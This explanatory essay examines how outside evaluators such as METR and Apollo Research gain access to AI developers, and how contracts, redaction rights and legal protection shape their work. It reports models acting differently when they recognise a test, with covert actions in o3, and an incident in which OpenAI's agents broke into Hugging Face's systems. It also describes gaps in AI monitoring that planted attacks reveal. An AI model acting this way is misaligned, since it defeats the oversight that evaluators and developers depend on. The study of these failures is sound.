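# Access to AI Companies for Outside Evaluators, and the Legal Protection of Those Evaluators

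## Outside evaluators and the access they need

An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests an AI model, or examines the safety practices of the company that builds it (the developer), without being part of that company. Outside evaluators try to establish whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether the developer's safeguards withstand attack. Developers summarize some of the findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Regulators, customers and insurers can use the findings to judge the developer's claims.

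Developers run such tests themselves, usually with better access than any outsider, but they also profit from a quick release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early, and cites cases in which British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed before release. However, its survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few saw a model early. The evaluations dealt mostly with what models can do, and comparatively little with how companies manage risk.

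### Four positions an evaluator can hold

Evaluators differ in who invites them, who pays them and who can dismiss them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Developers invite it to evaluate their models, and donors fund it. METR reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that would otherwise cost money. In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of around $71 million. A developer that dislikes METR's findings therefore cannot cut METR's funding, but it can stop inviting METR. That is a serious threat because METR needs to see unreleased models.

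A paid contractor has a stronger incentive to please the company. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment never depends on the result. That removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable results, but the contractor can still hope for another contract. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals to show what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

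An auditor or government body that acts under a law has a more secure position, because the developer cannot send it away, even if the developer pays for its work. Hardly anyone in AI holds this position yet. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but Brundage and colleagues describe participation in outside assessment as voluntary, so being a government body is not enough to secure access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has compared the evaluators it invites into its offices to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators, whereas a bank does not pick its examiner, a point that experts raised in CNA's *Anthropic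 grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Some outside evaluators are researchers who work uninvited, using ordinary accounts. A university or a grant funds them, or they pay for the work themselves. The developer didn't hire them and so can't dismiss them, but it can close their accounts. Some developers encourage limited kinds of this research. OpenAI, for instance, runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to reward people who report specified kinds of flaws, such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent in at least half of attempts.

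One organization can hold more than one of these positions. METR, for example, has tested unreleased models at developers' invitation and released models without the developers' involvement.

### What each level of access makes visible

Until recently, developers and evaluators lacked a shared vocabulary for how much access an evaluator has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time.

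Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities (the odds the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment), and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on data they choose). White-box access adds full access to the internals, so evaluators can read and alter the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes an answer) and retrain the model toward any objective.

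Charnock and colleagues then bundle the three aspects into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Access level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the unreleased model and to a version without safety training; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); hazardous topics in the training data; bare statements about internal test results; design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
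| AL2 | Fine-tuning; control over sampling; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Configuration of the model's tools; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Reading and changing activations; fine-tuning toward a custom objective; full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

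Suppose a released model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A researcher with an ordinary account cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. An evaluator with AL1 access can ask the same question of a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, with the filters off. The evaluator can also do this before the company releases the model.

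A little more training might still bring out a skill that no query reveals. With AL2 access, an evaluator can do that training and see what comes out. This matters when customers can fine-tune a model themselves. Charnock and colleagues expect AL2 access to give a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do.

An evaluator with AL2 may find no misbehavior and wonder whether the model behaves well only because it has recognized the test. Checking this requires AL3, the first level at which evaluators can change the model's activations. The evaluator can then suppress the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and see whether the behavior gets worse.

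The levels describe what was publicly known in January 2026, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that actual arrangements may differ. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model whose internals the developer keeps private. Time was often the scarcest resource. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones, repeat those that failed, or make much use of a large set of internal documents.

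### The case for going inside the model

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, argues for white-box access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The argument starts from evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently as a result. The paper first cites an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When the experimenters deleted passages in which the model's reasoning referred to being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard black-box access does not let evaluators edit a model's reasoning, so the experimenters could not have obtained either result through queries alone.

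Reading the chain of thought helps detect evaluation awareness only if the model writes its suspicion down. Anthropic examined the internals of its Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that showed up in the text. When it suppressed the corresponding internal patterns, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behavior. An outside evaluator limited to querying the model would have had no way to detect the unwritten signs.

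Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should get access to, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations. If a developer has built a way to switch off evaluation awareness for its own tests, outside evaluators should have it too. More generally, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, since today evaluators have to explain why they want more access.

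The numbers show convincingly that test results can depend on whether the model treats the situation as a test. They do not quite support Apollo Research's further claim that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always matters, though the assumption is reasonable as a precaution. The findings about Mythos Preview also come from Anthropic's study of its own model, using detection methods that may make mistakes, and outsiders would struggle to check them without the access in question. Apollo Research would also be among those given the access it asks for. The same kind of interest is present in much of this literature. For example, staff of both METR and Apollo Research helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the experiments than to the recommendations.

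### Documents and staff

Even complete access to a model's internals doesn't show whether the developer's monitoring covered every place where it used the model, or what people did when an alarm went off. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives such questions as a reason why testing the finished model is not enough. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose well before the stage at which outsiders had usually been allowed to test.

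To answer such questions, an evaluator needs access to records and people. The taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, includes some internal documents but no board-level material. According to Brundage and colleagues, an examination of the whole company could draw on board minutes, approval emails, message threads in which staff raised a concern, interviews with engineers and executives, and attendance at meetings. After the Hugging Face incident, METR set out the questions a proper investigation would have to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior. The Decoder reports that METR thought investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

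Some of this already happens on a smaller scale. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a 2026 Anthropic report, was based partly on five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The fullest form is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get roughly the access an employee has to systems, staff and documents. METR began working this way at Anthropic in October 2026.

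### Why the developer decides

By default, the developer decides what an evaluator can examine, because it controls the servers that run the model, keeps the records and employs the staff. Anyone can open an ordinary account, but deeper access requires the developer to switch on an interface, issue a login or make an engineer available, and it doesn't have to do so unless a contract or law requires it. This gives the developer considerable influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the public hears of it.

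Developers have real reasons to hesitate before granting access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can work out details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, that attackers could use a helpful-only version to assist a cyberattack, and that people who test models for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Long evaluations also occupy staff and can delay a release. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from leaks, METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and even most of its own staff can't see information at the strictest level.

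Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage these risks with methods used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that leave the model on the developer's servers. This argument by analogy seems plausible, but when they wrote, nobody had tried the deepest kind of access with an outside evaluator.

### Promises, contracts and legal protection

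A developer can promise access, but if it breaks the promise, usually only its reputation suffers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements OpenAI signed that November fell short. A contract is stronger because a court can enforce it, but the developer has to agree to it first, can bargain over every term and can decline to renew. A legal right to access is created by legislation and applies whether or not the developer agrees.

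Nearly every contract for deeper access comes with a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids the evaluator from revealing information the contract defines as confidential. In the excerpts OpenAI has published, this includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Such agreements make developers more willing to share internal information, but they can also prevent an evaluator from telling anyone about something important it has learned.

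A safe harbor is a commitment or a law that shields good-faith testing. A legal safe harbor protects the tester from legal action, and a technical safe harbor protects the tester's account from suspension. The uninvited researcher needs both most, having no contract to point to. (Brundage and colleagues also use the term for something else, leniency toward a company that finds its own violations through an audit, discloses them promptly and corrects them.)

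Whistleblower protection laws forbid retaliation against people who report specified wrongs or dangers through specified channels. Retaliation can include dismissal, a lawsuit or, for an outside evaluator, the loss of a contract or access. Brundage and colleagues regard these laws as a complement to audits because a company is less likely to mislead an auditor if its employees can safely report this to the government.

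An evaluator who can be sued or shut out for an unwelcome finding has reason to soften it, so access on those terms may do the public little good. But as long as developers decide who gets access, each protection also makes admitting an evaluator riskier for them. A developer that cannot stop a report or punish its author may invite fewer evaluators, choose gentler ones, or show them less. Whether protection and access support or undermine each other depends on whether developers respond this way and whether a legal right of access would prevent it.

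## Promises and contracts that grant access

In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The first was Anthropic's chief executive, who asked every leading AI company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to require the same of the other companies.

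Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He wrote that "we will do the same", with more information to follow soon. That statement did not specify when the evaluators would arrive, who they would be or how long they would stay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the research organization GovAI, credits only Amodei with promising an ongoing arrangement.

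Nobody appears able to enforce either promise. Neither statement is an agreement with an evaluator or gives anyone a right to demand access, so METR could hardly have sued Anthropic for on-site access. A regulator might fine a company for deceiving its customers or investors, but the fine would not give an evaluator access. A company that broke its promise would mainly face some bad press.

Even so, Anthropic followed through. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team access by October 15, less than five weeks after the promise. In November, OpenAI signed the agreements that Mowshowitz judged to fall short of Altman's pledge. That same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still described Anthropic's commitment as voluntary and unilateral. Amodei hoped to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time and proposed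 legislation that would cover embedded evaluators, so he evidently doesn't think promises are enough either.

### The White House accord and the companies' own frameworks

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. A board committee oversees this work and receives the reports.

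This is much less than Amodei promised. None of the quoted clauses gives the evaluator an employee's access, a minimum amount of time or a right to publish. A company could arguably comply by hiring a firm to go through a checklist once a year. The accord also creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves.

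*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory dismissed its evaluator, the White House could complain or ask Congress for a law, a possibility the accord leaves open.

The safety frameworks that developers publish are even vaguer. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's has the company work with third parties "when available and feasible". Since the developer decides what is appropriate or feasible, a company that invited nobody could claim to have followed its framework. Even where a law requires a company to follow its own framework, a regulator would have trouble proving a breach of such a clause.

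### Agreements with government institutes

Governments also obtained their first access by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2025 the government refocused its mandate on national security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the center's testing agreements with developers as voluntary. The center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 and also had no power to compel developers to take part.

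In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader American scheme. The federal government can examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release (Newsday, 2026), but developers choose whether to take part. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, has a leading role. A month has a little over 20 business days, so the longest federal review would last about as long as an ordinary evaluation under the EU's code of practice.

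The administration didn't immediately publish the terms. In a September 9 letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to release the framework. Without the text, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer that joins may leave halfway through a test, or what it may withhold. A developer that doesn't join breaks no rule. The government could still test that developer's released model, but under much the same conditions as any other customer. The government has some leverage that METR lacks, because it also buys AI services and can propose regulation.

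### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

A developer that gives an evaluator access normally signs a contract with them. METR's engagement at Anthropic in March 2026 shows how much depends on the contract's terms. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. One METR staff member worked in Anthropic's offices for three weeks and tested some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The staff member found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed at least one within a day.

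That is an impressive result for three weeks of work. But the engagement was a one-off that covered only part of the monitoring, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR's public report describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a problem. Anthropic responded quickly, so this gap did no visible harm, but a less cooperative company could have left the problems unfixed.

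METR's next engagement of this kind was shorter. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned for two days, but OpenAI agreed to two further visits, which brought the total to six days. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

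By October METR had six people at Anthropic, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The increase from one person to six lets METR examine several areas at once. It also makes the contract more important, because Anthropic and METR must now agree in advance how to handle situations that neither can foresee.

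### Scope and parity with staff

The scope clause defines which systems, documents and people the evaluator may examine. It protects the developer by keeping unrelated business plans off limits, and the evaluator by making clear that the developer authorized the testing. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend).

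A developer can use this clause to narrow an evaluation without lying, by offering the systems it is proud of and leaving out those it worries about. It can also choose when the evaluation happens, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favorable findings. A fixed end date gives the evaluator a reason to complete the planned tests and not investigate a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment and, where that isn't yet possible, periodic reviews that end when the evaluator has answered the agreed questions.

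A parity clause ties the evaluator's access to that of the developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues propose using employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, as the comparison. This has a practical advantage over a list of what the evaluator can access, because nobody has to amend the contract when staff access changes. If the risk team gets a new tool, for example, the evaluator gets it too.

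A promise of "employee-like" access could mean many things, because employees of the same company have very different levels of access. A developer that keeps training records from its own risk team can also keep them from an outside evaluator without breaking the promise. An evaluator would do better with a contract that names both the risk team and the staff who can see those records, and grants the access of whichever group has more.

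METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Withholding customer data and privileged information is easy to defend, and most safety questions can probably be answered without them. Withholding the architecture is harder to defend, because outsiders may need design details to judge how far they can trust a model's written reasoning. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore still decides when the stakes are high enough.

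### Requests for further access

Nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need. METR and Redwood Research, for example, asked OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts after noticing limitations in the material they first received. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a clause requiring the developer to grant requests for further relevant information unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

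This clause mostly protects the evaluator, but it also helps the developer. A developer that can add access later has less reason to argue over every document the evaluator might need before the work begins, and it gets time to arrange safeguards for sensitive material.

The clause's weak points are the word "relevant" and the potential for delay. A developer can dispute whether a request is necessary, or delay it by sending it to its lawyers and then to its security team. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both problems but don't propose a deadline for answers or a neutral person to settle disputes. I think a contract without either leaves the developer with most of the control that the clause was supposed to limit.

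### Security and information handling

Developers' most defensible reason for refusing access is that someone might steal or leak what the evaluator sees. Hurel and colleagues tried to break this concern into parts in a report for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank. They wrote it after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts, including people from evaluation organizations and AI companies.

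The report's matrix gives a rough severity rating for each combination of six types of access and seven risks. The types of access range from sending queries to working with model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. The report then matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

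An evaluator can use such a matrix to ask a developer which of the seven risks it has in mind and why the matching control isn't good enough, which is better than arguing about "security" in general. But the ratings cover only the risks of letting the evaluator in, not the risks of having nobody outside look at the system, so a cautious company lawyer could read the matrix as a list of reasons to refuse. Google supported the project, but the report states that it does not necessarily represent Google's views.

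The controls in the contract are company-managed laptops, background checks, escorts, activity logs and a ban on taking copies away. Other fields have long used similar rules. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts may read an opponent's source code on the opponent's secured computers, but every inspection is logged and they may not take copies away.

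These rules can make deeper access possible, because a developer can safely show more inside the building if nothing can leave it. But the developer can also learn from the logs which files the evaluator opened, and so what the evaluator suspects. If the company's lawyers must review the evaluator's notes, the company may even learn of a finding before the evaluator has worked out what it means. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes and records could undermine the assessment's independence. One remedy would be to show the logs to the security staff but not to the teams under examination.

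Evaluators also have their own safeguards. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff refer to "the playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR logs slips and near misses. Its policy also warns against betting on public prediction markets about subjects staff may have inside knowledge of.

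In its policy, METR also tells staff to base comments about AI developers only on public information, and discourages sweeping remarks, such as saying that a certain lab has nothing close to some capability. This makes it less risky for companies to give METR access. But it also means that the people who know most about a company's safety practices often can't correct a misleading public claim about those practices, except in an official report.

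According to Clubic, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Yet Charnock and colleagues recommend that coworkers outside the embedded team periodically review its findings, because people who share an office with a company's staff for months may grow too sympathetic to them. A strict separation would prevent that review. The contract could let one or two named reviewers see the work, but the parties would have to agree to this before signing.

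### Conflicts of interest and the Accenture arrangement

Conflict-of-interest clauses can require evaluators to disclose financial and personal ties, to rotate between assignments, or to wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait one year after leaving the job before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. These clauses protect the readers of the report, who cannot judge the evaluator's motives. Waiting periods also protect the developer's secrets.

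Applying these rules too strictly could exclude most of the people able to do the work, since many have worked for or with an AI company. A developer could even use an old connection as a pretext for rejecting a critical evaluator. Rotation also means that each newcomer must learn the company's systems again. Charnock and colleagues therefore place most weight on disclosure and on a ban on significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the result.

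Accenture, a large consulting firm, is a hard case for any such ban. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluation but considers pooled or government funding better.

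The arrangement has some advantages. Few organizations can do this work, and a firm with Accenture's resources could train evaluators much faster than a nonprofit could. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which METR's researchers may not, and it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees.

But Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, call for evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole may well meet those criteria, but Faculty's evaluation team might not if Anthropic supplies most of its work. A $1 billion investment in evaluation capacity also pays off only if developers keep hiring evaluators. And because Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, a finding that scared customers away from a leading model could hurt its main business even if no fee depended on the finding.

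This shows why a rule against payment by result is too weak on its own, though it doesn't show that Faculty will soften a report. Stronger terms would fix the fee for several years in advance, require it to be published, and prevent Anthropic from ending the work early without stating a cause. As of October, Faculty's partnership was at an early stage, with more limited access than METR had, so Anthropic and Accenture still had time to agree on such terms.

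### Liability and termination

The liability clause determines who bears the legal risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contractual safe harbor for testing within the agreed scope. Under this arrangement, an evaluator who goes outside the scope may lose legal protection as well as access. A developer that wants to limit testing can therefore draft the scope vaguely, so that the evaluator avoids any test that might fall outside it.

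Damages for leaks could have a similar effect. METR's announced funding commitments of around $71 million would cover little of a claim over stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A nonprofit liable for the full cost of such a leak might sensibly decline the most revealing kinds of access. A cap on damages, with exceptions for deliberate theft, would help.

Developers also worry that an evaluator's records could end up in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's records. Contracts can require the evaluator to warn the developer of a demand for records, where the law permits, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Such a clause is reasonable if the developer can't use it to delay a report that the evaluator may lawfully make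 to the authorities.

All the other clauses depend on the termination clause. A developer needs to be able to cut off access at once if somebody has stolen an evaluator's login. But if it can also do so for no reason, parity and the right to request documents last only as long as the developer likes how the work is going. An exit clause that lets the developer leave when the findings look bad has a similar effect. A safer contract would let the developer suspend access immediately for a stated security reason, but require it to restore access once the parties have fixed the problem. It would also give the evaluator time to finish open questions after any other kind of notice.

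Usually only the parties can enforce a contract, however good its terms, and an evaluator that sues a developer can expect few invitations from other developers. The public, which the evaluation is supposed to benefit, normally has no standing to enforce the contract.

### When a finding lies outside the scope

Suppose an evaluator is examining how quickly a developer's staff respond to safety alarms. In an incident log, she finds a note from an engineer who suspects that a recent training run rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes. The training records would show whether he is right, but they are outside the scope of her evaluation.

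An evaluator whose access rests only on a company's promise can ask for records. A friendly company may provide them quickly, but it may also refuse or end her visit, and she has no document to cite in response. Opening the files without permission could expose her to legal action. She will probably have signed a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the company's logs, so she is bound by a contract even though she can't enforce the promise of access.

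A narrow contract guarantees her access only to the alarms and the log. She can tell her contact at the company about the note and suggest an amendment, but the company can refuse without explanation. If she reads the training records anyway, she breaks the contract and may lose her protection from a lawsuit. The contract's wording also determines whether she can mention the note in her report. Charnock and colleagues would let the parties leave out matters beyond the scope only if this doesn't obscure a serious safety concern, but a narrow contract may lack that condition.

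If she has a right to request further access, she can ask in writing for the records of that run, and the developer must grant the request or give a specific reason for refusing. The developer might let her read the records in a locked room, or show her a random sample of the exercises it used to train the model. If it refuses, she has the refusal in writing, and under the escalation procedure that Charnock and colleagues recommend, she could take it to the senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board.

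The evaluator may still never see the records. The developer can cite trade secrecy as its specific reason for refusing, and unless the contract appoints someone to judge that claim, the developer's decision is final. Approval may also come too late. A three-week stay, the length of METR's first at Anthropic, has 15 working days. If the developer takes ten of them to approve her request, she has at most five left to find out whether the engineer was right.

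## Control over what evaluators publish

An evaluator who has seen a developer's records may not be free to disclose what they contain. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both phrases leave much to be negotiated, because a developer can give up one kind of control over a report and keep another.

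### Four powers over a report

An approval right lets the developer block a report's publication. Even if the developer never does so, the right can influence what evaluators write, since an evaluator who needs approval from the company's lawyers will probably write something the lawyers can approve.

A redaction right is weaker because the developer can delete only specified kinds of information. If those are just customer data and legal advice, most safety findings will stay in the report. But if they include all non-public information, the developer can delete nearly everything the evaluator learned from its access to the company.

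A right to comment lets the developer read the draft and object before publication, but the evaluator decides what to change. This can help readers, because the developer's engineers may catch mistakes that an outsider would miss. An exit clause lets the developer abandon the evaluation and block publication of the results. If the exit is silent, the evaluator also can't say that the developer took part.

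Suppose an evaluator plants 100 attacks in a company's systems, and the company's monitoring misses 40 of them because it never reads one type of log. If the company has the right to approve publication, it can keep all of this from the public. If it has the right to redact, it might delete the type of log and perhaps the number, but the evaluator can still write that the monitoring has a serious gap. If it can only comment, it can argue that ten of the attacks would never have worked, and the evaluator can correct the number or explain why she disagrees. An exit clause would let the company end the evaluation on the day it hears about the 40 attacks.

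A clause that looks like a redaction right can work as an approval right if the contract defines confidential information broadly. The Indian Express describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar evaluation firms from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Some agreements, including the one OpenAI has published excerpts from, count the evaluator's own work product as confidential. If a contract combined that definition with a consent requirement, the company could block the whole report.

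### Conclusions and evidence

A conclusion such as "the monitoring has a serious gap" is the evaluator's judgment and rarely reveals a trade secret, so a developer that wants to change it is usually protecting its reputation. The evidence behind the conclusion, however, may well contain secrets that would help a competitor or an attacker. A natural compromise is to let the evaluator control the conclusions and the developer redact the evidence. Anthropic gives a related reason for inviting evaluators. It can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows outsiders the information and has them share evidence and conclusions.

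Under this compromise, readers have to trust a judgment they can't fully check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should ask for as little of that trust as possible. Cotra reasons that the science of keeping AI under human control is very young and has no settled methods, so any verdict depends on difficult judgment calls. Outside scientists have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but Cotra thinks they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. Cotra adds that publishing the evidence makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator, but accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

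In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a case where the secret detail was itself the evidence of danger. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may improve them faster than it learns to control them. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, and METR also interviewed Anthropic's researchers.

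METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to a note at the top, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

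Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the deletions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that it had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That may be the most alarming claim in the assessment, and readers can't see the analysis behind it. A full account of what makes Anthropic's research faster would help outsiders judge how worried to be, but it would also help a competitor speed up. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid.

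Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the deletions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

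That argument deserves some weight. Cotra says one benefit of published evidence is that companies learn from one another's reports, and this is true for monitoring or alignment methods. But methods for speeding up research would spread in the same way and do harm, so the case for redaction is much stronger here than it would be for evidence about a company's safeguards. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, however, and its commercial interest favored the same deletions as its safety argument, so nobody outside the company can tell which was the reason for a particular deletion.

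METR was still free to state its conclusions, and it used that freedom to dispute parts of Anthropic's public account. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and published that number. It also wrote that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic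 could have blocked any of METR's statements if it had held a right to approve them.

However, redacting evidence also affected how METR could state its conclusions. KSL reports that METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. A precise estimate can reveal the data behind it, so a developer with the right to redact evidence can make conclusions vaguer. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redacting ambiguous evidence matters more than redacting clear evidence, because readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what it means, which Cotra wanted to avoid. A second evaluator could reduce the problem by reading the unredacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publishing whether it agrees with METR.

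### METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models

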